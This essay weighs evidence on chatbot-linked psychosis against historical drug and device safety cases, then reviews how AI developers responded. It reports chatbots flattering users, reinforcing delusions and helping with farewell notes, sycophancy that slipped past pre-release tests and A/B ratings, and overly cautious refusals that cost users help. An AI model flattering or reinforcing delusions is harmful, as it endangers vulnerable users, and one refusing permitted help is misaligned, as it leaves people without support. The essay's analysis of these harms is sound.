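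One way to find out is a cohort study, which follows a large group of people, measures how much each one uses chatbots, and records who becomes ill. At the usual rate of 27 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow about 90,000 heavy users and 90,000 light users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 1.6 million people in each group. They would need usage records, because people are bad at estimating their own hours. They would also need to assess everyone's symptoms at the start, since Buck and Maheux's survey suggests that heavy users are already at higher risk.

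Developers could avoid much of that last problem by giving each new model to a randomly chosen half of their users a few months before the rest. The two halves should then differ only in which model they had. Suppose a company did this in a country of 6 million people, half of whom used its chatbot. In a year, each half of the users would have about 400 new psychotic disorders, enough to detect a difference of about 20%. If the gap were only three months, the difference would have to be about 40% to be detected.

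After a company withdraws a model, researchers could also check whether hospital admissions fall most among the people who had used it most. This is less reliable, because other things may change at the same time.

New state laws on AI companions could provide another comparison. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, and Washington and Oregon have since passed similar ones. Researchers could compare the change in emergency visits after each law took effect with the change over the same period in states without one. But a developer may change its product everywhere at once, which would leave no unaffected states for comparison. The laws also mainly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which may do little to prevent psychosis.

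A study of hospital admissions also needs a way to connect them to chatbot use. Developers have records of who used which model, and hospitals have records of who became ill. An independent body could match the two, with users' consent, and publish only the totals, so that the developer would not learn who was ill.

Even a simple national count of first psychotic episodes, if complete, should be enough to detect AI psychosis at the rate Scott Alexander estimates, provided that chatbots caused all of those cases and other influences stayed steady. His strict estimate of 1 case per 100,000 people a year would mean about 1,400 cases among the roughly 140 million American adults who use chatbots weekly. At the usual rate, the United States would have about 92,000 first episodes a year, and chance alone would rarely make two years differ by more than about 840.

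## What delays and false alarms have cost in drugs and devices

A count like that would take at least a year, and people would keep using chatbots in the meantime. Makers and regulators of drugs and devices have often had to decide what to do before they had such a count. Some acted too late, and others responded to a danger in a way that caused harm. In several cases, researchers later measured the damage.

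### Opren

Benoxaprofen was an arthritis drug that the American company Eli Lilly sold in Britain as Opren, through its subsidiary Dista. Britain was the first country to license it, in March 1980. The drug stayed in the body long enough that patients took it only once a day. More than 500,000 people in Britain received it within two years, according to *The Avoidable Scandal*, a study of how experts treated the evidence about it.

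Opren's long stay in the body was dangerous for older patients. Early tests on 17 healthy men aged 21 to 55 had found that half a dose was gone after 30 to 35 hours, but most people who took Opren were elderly. At a meeting Lilly organised in Paris in June 1981, researchers led by Ronnie Hamdy reported that elderly women on the usual dose took an average of 111 hours to clear half of it. Another team found an average of 101 hours in eight elderly patients, whose blood levels of the drug kept rising throughout ten days of treatment.

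A drug taken daily builds up until the body removes as much each day as the patient takes. In a healthy young man who eliminates half the drug every 33 hours, the amount in the body levels off at about two and a half doses. In an elderly woman who needs 111 hours, it could level off at about seven doses, nearly three times as much from the same pills.

Dista asked the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government on drugs, to recommend halving the dose for elderly patients. The committee refused in November 1981. Kenneth Clarke, the health minister, defended its handling of the drug in a Commons debate on 27 January 1983. According to Hansard, he said that the studies conflicted and that none contained specific evidence of harm.

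Clarke was right that nobody had yet linked the build-up to liver or kidney damage. But the committee was deciding whether to lower a dose, which needs much less evidence than a ban. Hamdy's team thought that elderly patients might get the same benefit from a lower dose. If the team was wrong, some patients would have been in more pain until their doctors raised the dose again.

Meanwhile, doctors were reporting suspected reactions on the yellow cards that gave the British reporting system its name. By August 1981 the committee had received about 2,000 reports for Opren, an unprecedented number, but nearly 1,500 concerned skin and nail problems expected from the trials. Patients did not always connect their symptoms with the drug. John Farr, a member of Parliament who had taken Opren for about three months, told the Commons that he first blamed his burning skin on something unusual in the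 local sunlight.

By February 1982 the committee also had 24 reports of liver disorders, including two deaths. In March two Belfast doctors, Hugh Taggart and Joan Alderdice, sent the committee and Dista an account of five women in their eighties who had become jaundiced and died after taking Opren for three to seven months. Opren was the only treatment all five had received, and post-mortem examinations had ruled out hepatitis and blocked bile ducts. Dista's medical director suspected other causes until April, when doctors in Scotland published three similar cases.

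Taggart and Alderdice published their report in May 1982. That month a member of Parliament asked Clarke whether he was satisfied that the drug was safe. In a written answer recorded in Hansard for 13 May, Clarke listed liver and kidney impairment among the reported effects and described them as "common to other drugs in this group". He added that doctors already had advice to give lower doses to patients with weak kidneys, who included many of the elderly. The committee recommended the lower dose for all elderly patients in June. The government suspended the drug's licence on 4 August, and Lilly stopped selling it the same day.

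Clarke argued that people over 80 often die of something other than the drug, so a doctor can draw a conclusion only when several of them die in a similar way. This is a good argument against relying on the number of deaths, because if only 2% of Opren's users had died of any cause in a year, that would have been 10,000 people. But the Belfast doctors had seen several people die in a similar way, and the committee knew this by March.

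Newspapers often reported more than 60 deaths. The committee received 28 reports of deaths in the 18 months to March 1982, and another 33 in the next four months. Much of the increase probably came from doctors who recognised old cases after reading about the Belfast patients. The total later reached 76. In a written answer in Hansard on 25 January 1983, Clarke said the committee thought the drug had probably caused "rather under half" of them. That suggests about 35 deaths, plus any that nobody reported.

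No one can say how many of those people would have lived if the committee had agreed to the lower dose in November. The reports show when doctors wrote in, which may be long after a patient died. And even on half the dose, an elderly patient would have had about 40% more of the drug in her body than a healthy man on the full dose.

Teeling Smith (1982) noted in *Adverse reactions and the community* that some critics of the suspension thought the committee had been too slow and others thought it had been too hasty. *The Avoidable Scandal* argues that the delay led to deaths and also deprived arthritis patients of a useful drug, which a lower dose might have kept on the market, though nobody tested this. But by July 1982 the committee had fewer options than in the previous autumn. It considered advising against the drug for elderly patients only, but decided that the advice might not reach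 all of them quickly enough. It also had too little experience with younger patients to know whether the drug was safe for them.

### One failure in a thousand

In March 2005 a 21-year-old American student with an inherited heart condition died on a cycling trip. His implanted defibrillator, which was supposed to shock his heart back into rhythm, had short-circuited. His cardiologists, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, learned that the manufacturer, Guidant, knew of 25 other failures of the same kind. Guidant had corrected the fault in 2002 without telling doctors, and had kept selling units built before the correction.

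Hauser and Maron pressed the company to warn other doctors. Guidant declined because failures were rare and a warning might lead patients to have risky operations they did not need. The two cardiologists then went to the *New York Times*. Guidant wrote to doctors in May, just before the newspaper published the story, and recalled the devices in June.

The 26 known failures were among roughly 26,000 devices, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate was probably higher, because a failed device looks like a working one until somebody tests it or the patient needs it. But a failure kills only if the patient's heart needs a shock before anyone notices the failure.

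Replacing a defibrillator is also dangerous. Gould and Krahn (2006) surveyed Canadian hospitals about patients whose devices were under recall or a similar notice. Of the 533 who had them replaced, 5.8% suffered a major complication and two died. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reports that both deaths followed infections that required surgeons to remove the wires connecting the device to the heart. It also says the replacements caused more complications than the faults did, and cites two other studies that found major complications in 4.1% and 4.9% of patients who had the device replaced.

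Two deaths in 533 patients is about 1 in 270, nearly four times the known failure rate of Guidant's device. With so few deaths, the real risk could be several times lower or higher, and the Canadian patients had different models with different faults. But Guidant was probably right that, for an average patient with this device, surgery was more dangerous than keeping it.

That did not justify the company's silence. Guidant already had a corrected version, so even one failure was reason enough to stop selling the old one in 2002, at the cost of the unsold stock. It could also have told doctors, who knew which patients were most likely to need a shock and could have offered those few a replacement. Because Guidant didn't tell them, the student's doctors could not make that choice. Guidant later pleaded guilty to withholding information from the FDA, and a court fined it $296 million.

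An AI developer that has fixed a dangerous fault in its newest model but still offers the old one to business customers is in much the same position as Guidant in 2002. Moving those customers to the new model may be inconvenient, but unlike replacing an implanted device, it doesn't require surgery.

### The 1995 pill warning

The Committee on Safety of Medicines made a different mistake 13 years after Opren. On 19 October 1995 it warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained one of two newer hormones, carried twice as high a risk of a blood clot in a vein as older pills. It advised women to finish their current course and then talk to their doctor.

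Three studies had found the increase in clots, so the evidence was much stronger than a handful of case reports. But the risk was small to begin with. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women had a clot on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. Women mostly heard that the newer pills doubled the risk rather than that they added one case per 7,000 women, though both descriptions are accurate.

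Many women stopped taking the pill immediately. Laurance (1997), in *Health: Abortions leapt after Pill scare*, reported an official study's estimate of 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions resulting from this. Gigerenzer gives an estimate of 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales over the following year.

These totals depend on a guess about what would have happened without the warning. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, estimated the warning's effect by comparing the change in conceptions after October 1995 with the change at the same time of year in 1994. They found that the warning raised conceptions by about 7% and abortions by about 9%, although the rise in abortions could have been between 4% and 15%. A seasonal pattern is an unlikely explanation, because they found no such jump after October 1996 or October 1997.

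Everyone had received the same advice, but it did the most damage among women who were younger or poorer. Conceptions rose by 8% to 11% among women under 30, but by less than 5% among women in their early thirties. Births rose by 10% among women outside the labour force, with no clear increase among professional and managerial women.

It is less clear how many women gave up the pill. A survey by BPAS, a charity that carried out 18% of abortions in England and Wales, found that 41% of women stopped immediately and 61% did not finish the course, according to The Independent. The official study suggested that only about one in twenty pill users had stopped because of the warning. BPAS probably surveyed women who had come to its clinics, so it would have missed most of those who stayed on the pill or changed brands without trouble.

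The European drug regulator's figures, reproduced in *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*, suggest that the committee was roughly right about the increased risk of clots, although Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved it. Each year, about 2 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill have a clot, compared with 5 to 7 in 10,000 on the older pills and 9 to 12 in 10,000 on the newer ones.

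The main harm from the warning was the unwanted pregnancies. Critics have often pointed out that pregnancy is riskier than the pills were, and the same review gives a rate of 20 clots per 10,000 women who are pregnant or have recently given birth. But the warning did not necessarily cause more clots than it prevented. At that rate, 30,000 extra pregnancies would mean about 60 clots, some 30 more than if the same women had stayed on the newer pills. Around 65,000 other women switching to an older pill for a year would have prevented about 30 clots, and more than a million British women had been taking the newer pills.

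The committee had solid evidence and women were entitled to know about it, so raising the threshold for action would not have been a good way to prevent them. A better announcement might have helped. According to *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999), the committee issued its warning before the studies had been published, and many doctors received their letters only after the story was in the news, so a frightened woman who rang her doctor that day might have found the doctor knew no more than she did. The same had happened with Opren, when the government told the press about the suspension before its 98,000 letters could reach doctors.

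Gigerenzer believes there would have been no such panic if the committee and the press had given the absolute risk. That is plausible, but nobody can test it now, and calmer wording may not be enough. Britain's Office for National Statistics also links rises in conceptions to earlier pill scares in 1976–77, 1983 and 1986. Still, the absolute risk is easy to include, so a chatbot developer that announced a doubled risk of psychosis should also give the usual rate.

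### Antidepressants and young people

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and researchers still disagree about a boxed warning that the agency ordered for antidepressants in October 2004. The FDA had pooled 24 trials of the drugs in about 4,400 children and adolescents. Roughly 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24.

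The warning called for close monitoring of young patients, especially in the first weeks of treatment, but many doctors seem to have prescribed less instead. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 11 American health plans and found that, by the second year after the warning, antidepressant use was 31% lower among adolescents and 24% lower among young adults than expected from the earlier trend.

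It is harder to establish whether this led to more suicide attempts. In the same records, hospital treatment for one kind of injury rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign of more attempts. Suicide deaths did not change. Catherine Barber and two colleagues at Harvard objected that the measure missed most attempts and counted many injuries that were not attempts, and that more direct national figures showed no rise.

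An earlier study by Robert Gibbons and colleagues (2007) linked a 14% rise in suicides among young Americans between 2003 and 2004 to a fall in antidepressant prescriptions after regulators' warnings. But critics pointed out that prescriptions to this age group had hardly fallen in 2004. They fell in 2005, when early figures showed fewer suicides among the young.

Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on the 2014 study, reviewed the better-designed research with colleagues in 2024. They concluded that the warning had reduced treatment and contributed to more suicides among young people. The fall in treatment is well supported, but the effect on deaths is much less certain, for the same reason that chatbots' effect on suicide is hard to detect.

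Unlike the early reports about varenicline, the stop-smoking drug, the evidence behind this warning came from randomised trials, so it would have met almost any threshold for telling doctors. But the trials could not show how doctors and parents would react. Untreated depression can also lead to suicide, so the warning was safe only if most patients who needed treatment still got it, through drugs or therapy.

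### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the CDC had 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Doctors can often correct intussusception without surgery, but it can be fatal without treatment.

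The CDC knew of 12 infants who had developed intussusception within a week of a dose of RotaShield. That number alone was no cause for concern. About 1 American infant in 2,000 develops the condition each year without any vaccine, so after about 1.5 million doses, around 15 infants should have developed it within a week of a dose by coincidence.

But doctors usually report only some of the cases they see, so 12 reports could mean many more cases. The timing was also suspicious, because most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually their first. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed the condition, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. Early figures from Minnesota and a Californian health plan also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk, though they were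 based on very few cases.

The CDC asked doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999, and the CDC's advisers dropped their recommendation a week later. In 2001 Trudy Murphy and colleagues published a comparison of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it. In the 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the risk was about 22 times the usual risk. The vaccine caused one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants who received it.

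So the alarm was correct, and anyone who had waited for the reports to exceed the background rate would have missed the harm. Withdrawing the vaccine was also defensible in the United States, where rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year. Without it, more American children would be very ill for a few days, but nearly all could get fluids in a hospital.

Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year, 82% of them in the poorest countries. If the RotaShield vaccine had reached a tenth of the world's infants, about 13 million a year, and halved their risk of dying from rotavirus, it would have prevented about 22,000 deaths a year. At one extra case per 10,000 infants, it would also have caused about 1,300 cases of intussusception a year. Even if all 1,300 infants had died, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed.

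Those assumptions are generous. RotaShield was expensive, nobody knew how well it would work in the poorest countries, and new vaccines at that time often took ten years or more to reach them. It would be wrong to blame the withdrawal for every rotavirus death that followed. But it did end the chance that RotaShield would prevent some of those deaths, because the manufacturer stopped making the vaccine and few governments wanted to give their children one that Americans had rejected.

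Two replacement vaccines reached the market in 2004 and 2006. Each maker had tested its vaccine on more than 60,000 infants, largely to rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's. The World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries in 2009. Later monitoring found that the replacements also cause a few cases of intussusception, though fewer than RotaShield did. Regulators kept the vaccines in use and told parents about the risk.

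The American decision might have done less harm abroad if the manufacturer had continued to supply countries that wanted the vaccine, or if those countries' regulators had immediately run their own trials. South Africa's pause of the Janssen vaccine in 2021 is another example of a step that does more harm where people have fewer alternatives.

### The products that regulators did not withdraw

These cases are all famous, most of them because something went badly wrong. They show how much harm a delay or a careless warning can do, but not how often that happens. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) studied delays more systematically in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed*. They found 95 prescription drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1950 and 2013 at least partly because of deaths.

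The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal could be measured for 81 drugs launched after 1950. Thirty-one were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of that report, 12 in the second year, and the other 38 (47%) later. Over the decades, doctors reported first deaths sooner after a drug's launch, but the time from that report to a withdrawal did not shorten.

Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. Drugs that killed people at normal doses stayed on sale for an average of four years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years for drugs that killed through overdose. A death from an overdose is weaker evidence that a drug is unsafe for people who take it as prescribed. Onakpoya and colleagues also had no information on what regulators did before a withdrawal, so a drug that stayed on sale for five years may have carried a strong warning for four of them.

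One proposal is that an agency could temporarily suspend a drug when it receives a report of a death, while it asks other countries whether they have had similar reports. Under this proposal, a single report would not be enough to withdraw the drug permanently. Natalizumab, for example, came off the market after some patients died, but it later returned with new safeguards.

Suspending every drug after a single reported death would be hard to sustain, because nearly every widely used drug has at least one reported death among its users, and a suspension can harm people who depend on the drug. New Statesman (2021) quotes Bill Inman, one of the founders of the yellow card system, on the withdrawal of Zomax, a painkiller that was unusually good at controlling pain from cancer that had spread to the bones. Inman complained that nobody had considered "some 400 patients with terminal cancer", many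 of whom suffered severely without it. A small risk of a fatal reaction matters little to someone who is already dying, so a regulator could have let those patients keep taking Zomax and withdrawn it for everyone else.

Case reports were the evidence behind 79 of the 95 withdrawals (83%). *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a larger study that covered withdrawals for any adverse reaction, found that 72% rested on anecdotal reports. Supporters of early action might take these figures as proof that case reports are usually right.

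It is not, because a drug could get onto either list without having caused the harm. Later events support the decision for a few of the 95. Asthma deaths in New Zealand, for example, fell sharply after the country took the inhaled drug fenoterol off the market. For others, Onakpoya and colleagues say that nobody clearly demonstrated cause and effect, and that experts have disagreed about whether the drug should have been withdrawn.

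The 2015 list also leaves out every drug that regulators kept on the market after a reported death. Some of those drugs were harmless and the death was a coincidence, while others were dangerous and are still on sale. Without them, nobody can work out how often suspending a drug after the first reported death would have been a mistake. Because the list contains only withdrawn products, it would be misleading to tell an AI developer, based on it, that companies "usually" wait too long.

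Venning's review avoided this problem by starting with first reports instead of withdrawals, but it was small. Nobody seems to have done the same for deaths, by taking every product with a first suspected death in a given year and finding out how many had caused the death.

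## How AI developers have responded, and what restrictions cost users

The makers of Opren and RotaShield could stop selling their products, but they could not alter the doses that patients had already taken home or received. An AI developer can change its product for every user within a day and reverse the change the day after. Developers have shown since April 2025 that they can act very fast, but they have rarely tried to find out what users lose when they do. Much less is therefore known about those losses, although people who favour acting on the first severe reports often assume they are small because changes are quick and reversible.

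### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the update had a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates and explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

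OpenAI tested the model's personality and its answers to fixed questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered what a malicious user could get the model to do, along with its answers to questions about suicide and health, so a model can pass both sets of tests and still praise an ordinary user's very bad ideas.

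OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the current one. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. Users seemed to like the update, but OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test mostly confirmed that the training had worked.

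An average rating would have hidden a rare harm in any case. If the update seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000 and 50,000 people took part in the test, about five of them would be harmed, and their ratings would barely change the average. Those five might even have given high ratings, as Sharma and colleagues' thumbs-up figures for Claude suggest, so an A/B test may count some of the harm as success.

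The only warning came from experienced staff who had spent time chatting with the model. Some of them said it "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the good test results over their impressions and launched the update. A week later, it said this had been "the wrong call".

This is easier to say in hindsight, because testers may feel that many harmless updates are slightly off, and OpenAI does not say how often they do. But holding back an update for another week of testing does users very little harm, so by the threshold argument even a vague worry could justify the delay. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good.

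The rollback is the best example so far of fast action, with little downside, on a harmful fault in an AI system, but it was an unusually easy case because the fault affected nearly everyone and had begun on a known date. OpenAI acted on user feedback and its own monitoring. It did not cite any illness or death, or measure whether the update had harmed anyone. Restoring the old model could not undo the conversations people had already had. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

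### Cases, a lawsuit and a set of figures

The restored version of GPT-4o also had problems. On 4 August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had in some instances "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare and began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. Individual cases seem to have prompted this response, since OpenAI cited no rates and the best-known lawsuit was not filed until three weeks later.

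Three days later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By the end of the month it had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, but it kept GPT-4o available for another six months. When a change is easy to reverse, customer pressure can easily undo it, even if it has made the product safer.

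On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The same day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*, which did not mention the lawsuit. OpenAI said it had planned to wait until after its next major update but was writing sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, the model might give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide, then break its own rules many messages later.

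By OpenAI's account, reported cases brought the announcement forward, but some of the work was already under way. Outsiders cannot tell how much the lawsuit also influenced the decision. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, including an alert to parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. The company also said it would send some sensitive conversations to its slower "reasoning" models, because its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

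In October, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards, both in conversations about psychosis, mania and other mental health problems and in those about suicide and self-harm. In conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot, it estimated a reduction of about 80%. The estimates were based on real traffic and compared the updated model with the mid-August version of GPT-5.

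Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52%, even though they compared the new version with GPT-4o, which should have made the improvement larger. If GPT-5 began 25% better than GPT-4o and then improved by another 65%, it should have ended up about 74% better, but the clinicians found a 39% improvement for mental health emergencies. Both figures could be right, since they come from different conversations and judges, but the larger one doesn't reliably indicate what an outside psychiatrist would find. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

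Even if a reported fall in the share of bad replies is accurate, the risk to users may not fall in proportion. Suppose the share falls from 3% to 1%, about the reduction OpenAI reported. For someone who gets a single reply, the risk falls by two thirds. For someone who gets 100 replies in a night, the chance of at least one bad reply falls only from 95% to 63%, assuming replies are independent. By this measure, the heaviest users, who worry clinicians most, would benefit least. They might still benefit a lot if the harm comes from repeated flattery, since they would get a third as much of it.

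OpenAI did not report whether fewer users became ill, went to hospital or died.

### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for people under 18. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them on 25 November, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The change affected about two million of its 20 million users.

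Character.AI told SiliconANGLE (2025) and other outlets that it was responding to recent news reports and questions from regulators. It said it was concerned about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, notes that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Futurism points out that the company's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research.

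The company acted almost entirely on case reports, under publicity and legal pressure. It may well have been right. If the danger lies in a lonely 14-year-old talking to an invented friend every night, correcting individual replies will not remove it. But the company had the records to check, for example, whether the teenagers who used the product most were the ones who talked about hurting themselves, and it published no such analysis. No study seems to have established whether the two million were better or worse off a few months later.

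### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, people associated it with AI psychosis more than any other model. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did not give harm as a reason for the removal.

That share makes the loss look smaller than it was. With about 850 million weekly users, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The share must also have been higher among people who could choose the model, since the company had restored it only for paying subscribers. Two weeks' notice was at least an improvement on August, when most users lost the model with almost no notice.

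Businesses could still buy access to GPT-4o in August 2026 through the API, the service that lets developers build on OpenAI's models. Selling it would be hard to defend if OpenAI thought the model was too dangerous for the public, for the same reason that Guidant should not have kept selling its old defibrillators. Otherwise, the retirement was an ordinary product decision, and people are wrong to cite it as proof that OpenAI acted on the case reports.

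### Changes during 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use safety notes from a user's earlier conversations. A separate model writes these short notes when a user shows signs of suicidal intent or of planning to hurt someone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that safe replies in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe replies to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

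OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, while it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The chatbot restricts conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, Ortutay (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that it automatically moves people into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Seven weeks after the launch, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the chatbot an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

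The most useful evidence on whether the developers' responses changed the models comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab outside the companies. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users in crisis. GPT-4o and two other older models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. They almost never endorsed suicide, but they still sometimes helped with a farewell note if the user presented it as a writing task.

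This is a large improvement, and it appeared at several companies, so no single lawsuit or policy explains it. Some of it may have come from general improvements in the models. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, without the safeguards that ordinary users had, which may exaggerate the difference. But for the newer models, it found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the API, except that they displayed crisis resources.

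*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on less encouraging research, which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Both results could be right, since a model can refer people much more often than its predecessor and still often fail to do so.

On 30 October OpenAI tightened its limits on conversations about violence. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It will also be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. The company said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, but that count doesn't measure how many of those people were dangerous. It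 promised a fuller report in early 2027.

### Losing a companion

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He did not say how many users were affected or how badly. The figures OpenAI published 13 days later were about ChatGPT's replies, so they do not show that the problems themselves had gone away.

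Users protested the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the removal. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in about 13% they said their work depended on it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people chose to write them for an audience, so they show that some users cared a great deal but not how many did.

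Some of those users thought that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes this. Users may still miss the way an older model talked, even if the newer one is better.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company altered or removed an AI companion. Fifteen of these changes were made at least partly for safety or to comply with rules, a category that includes disputes over copyright and app-store policies. To look for effects, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before and 14 days after 19 of the changes. They used software to estimate what share expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and similar states. To allow for outside events, they also tracked communities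 devoted to films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes, and rose more when a change removed something that users' relationships with the chatbot depended on. This is the best evidence that restrictions can hurt people, and a developer should take it seriously, but it has weaknesses. Most changes were listed only because they had a documented backlash, so the average describes changes that upset people. The people who post in the week after a companion disappears may not be the ones who posted the week before. The software classifies posts by their language, and a user who writes that life isn't worth living without a chatbot may or may not be in danger.

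Anyone who dismisses the reports of AI psychosis because they have no denominator should be just as cautious about these posts. A company that would investigate one credible report of a suicide that followed a conversation should also investigate a report of one that followed a restriction. Before Character.AI closed its chats to minors, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some minors might harm themselves if they lost a companion too abruptly, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

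Developers could reduce this harm without giving up the restriction. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they knew in advance that their conversations with an AI would end. Yet in 20 of the 30 cases, the company did not explain the change adequately beforehand. In 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. When a model is dangerous, giving notice leaves people exposed to it for longer. A company could avoid this by restricting the riskiest conversations at once and giving notice before it removes the rest.

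### Interrupted and monitored conversations

A gentler restriction is to route difficult messages to a more careful model. OpenAI began testing this in September 2025, and some users objected that ChatGPT was switching models mid-conversation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, explained that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. Users could find out which model was answering by asking.

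If the message was harmless, the user gets a somewhat stiffer reply and can carry on. But people who are grieving or frightened are the most likely to trigger the switch, and some of them were getting help from the conversation it interrupted. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", three months after Altman said it could relax most restrictions. The company published no count of such replies. It has estimated how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis, but not how often it fails people who were never in danger.

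OpenAI has begun to check whether its safeguards make chats worse for users. When it introduced the notes that carry warnings between conversations, it tested their effect on everyday chats and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. But any decline in quality would occur mainly in sensitive chats, and user preference had already proved misleading for the company in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledged that most tests had concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about ordinary conversations over stress or a difficult relationship. The benchmark, which more than 80 mental health professionals helped develop, also covers these ordinary conversations.

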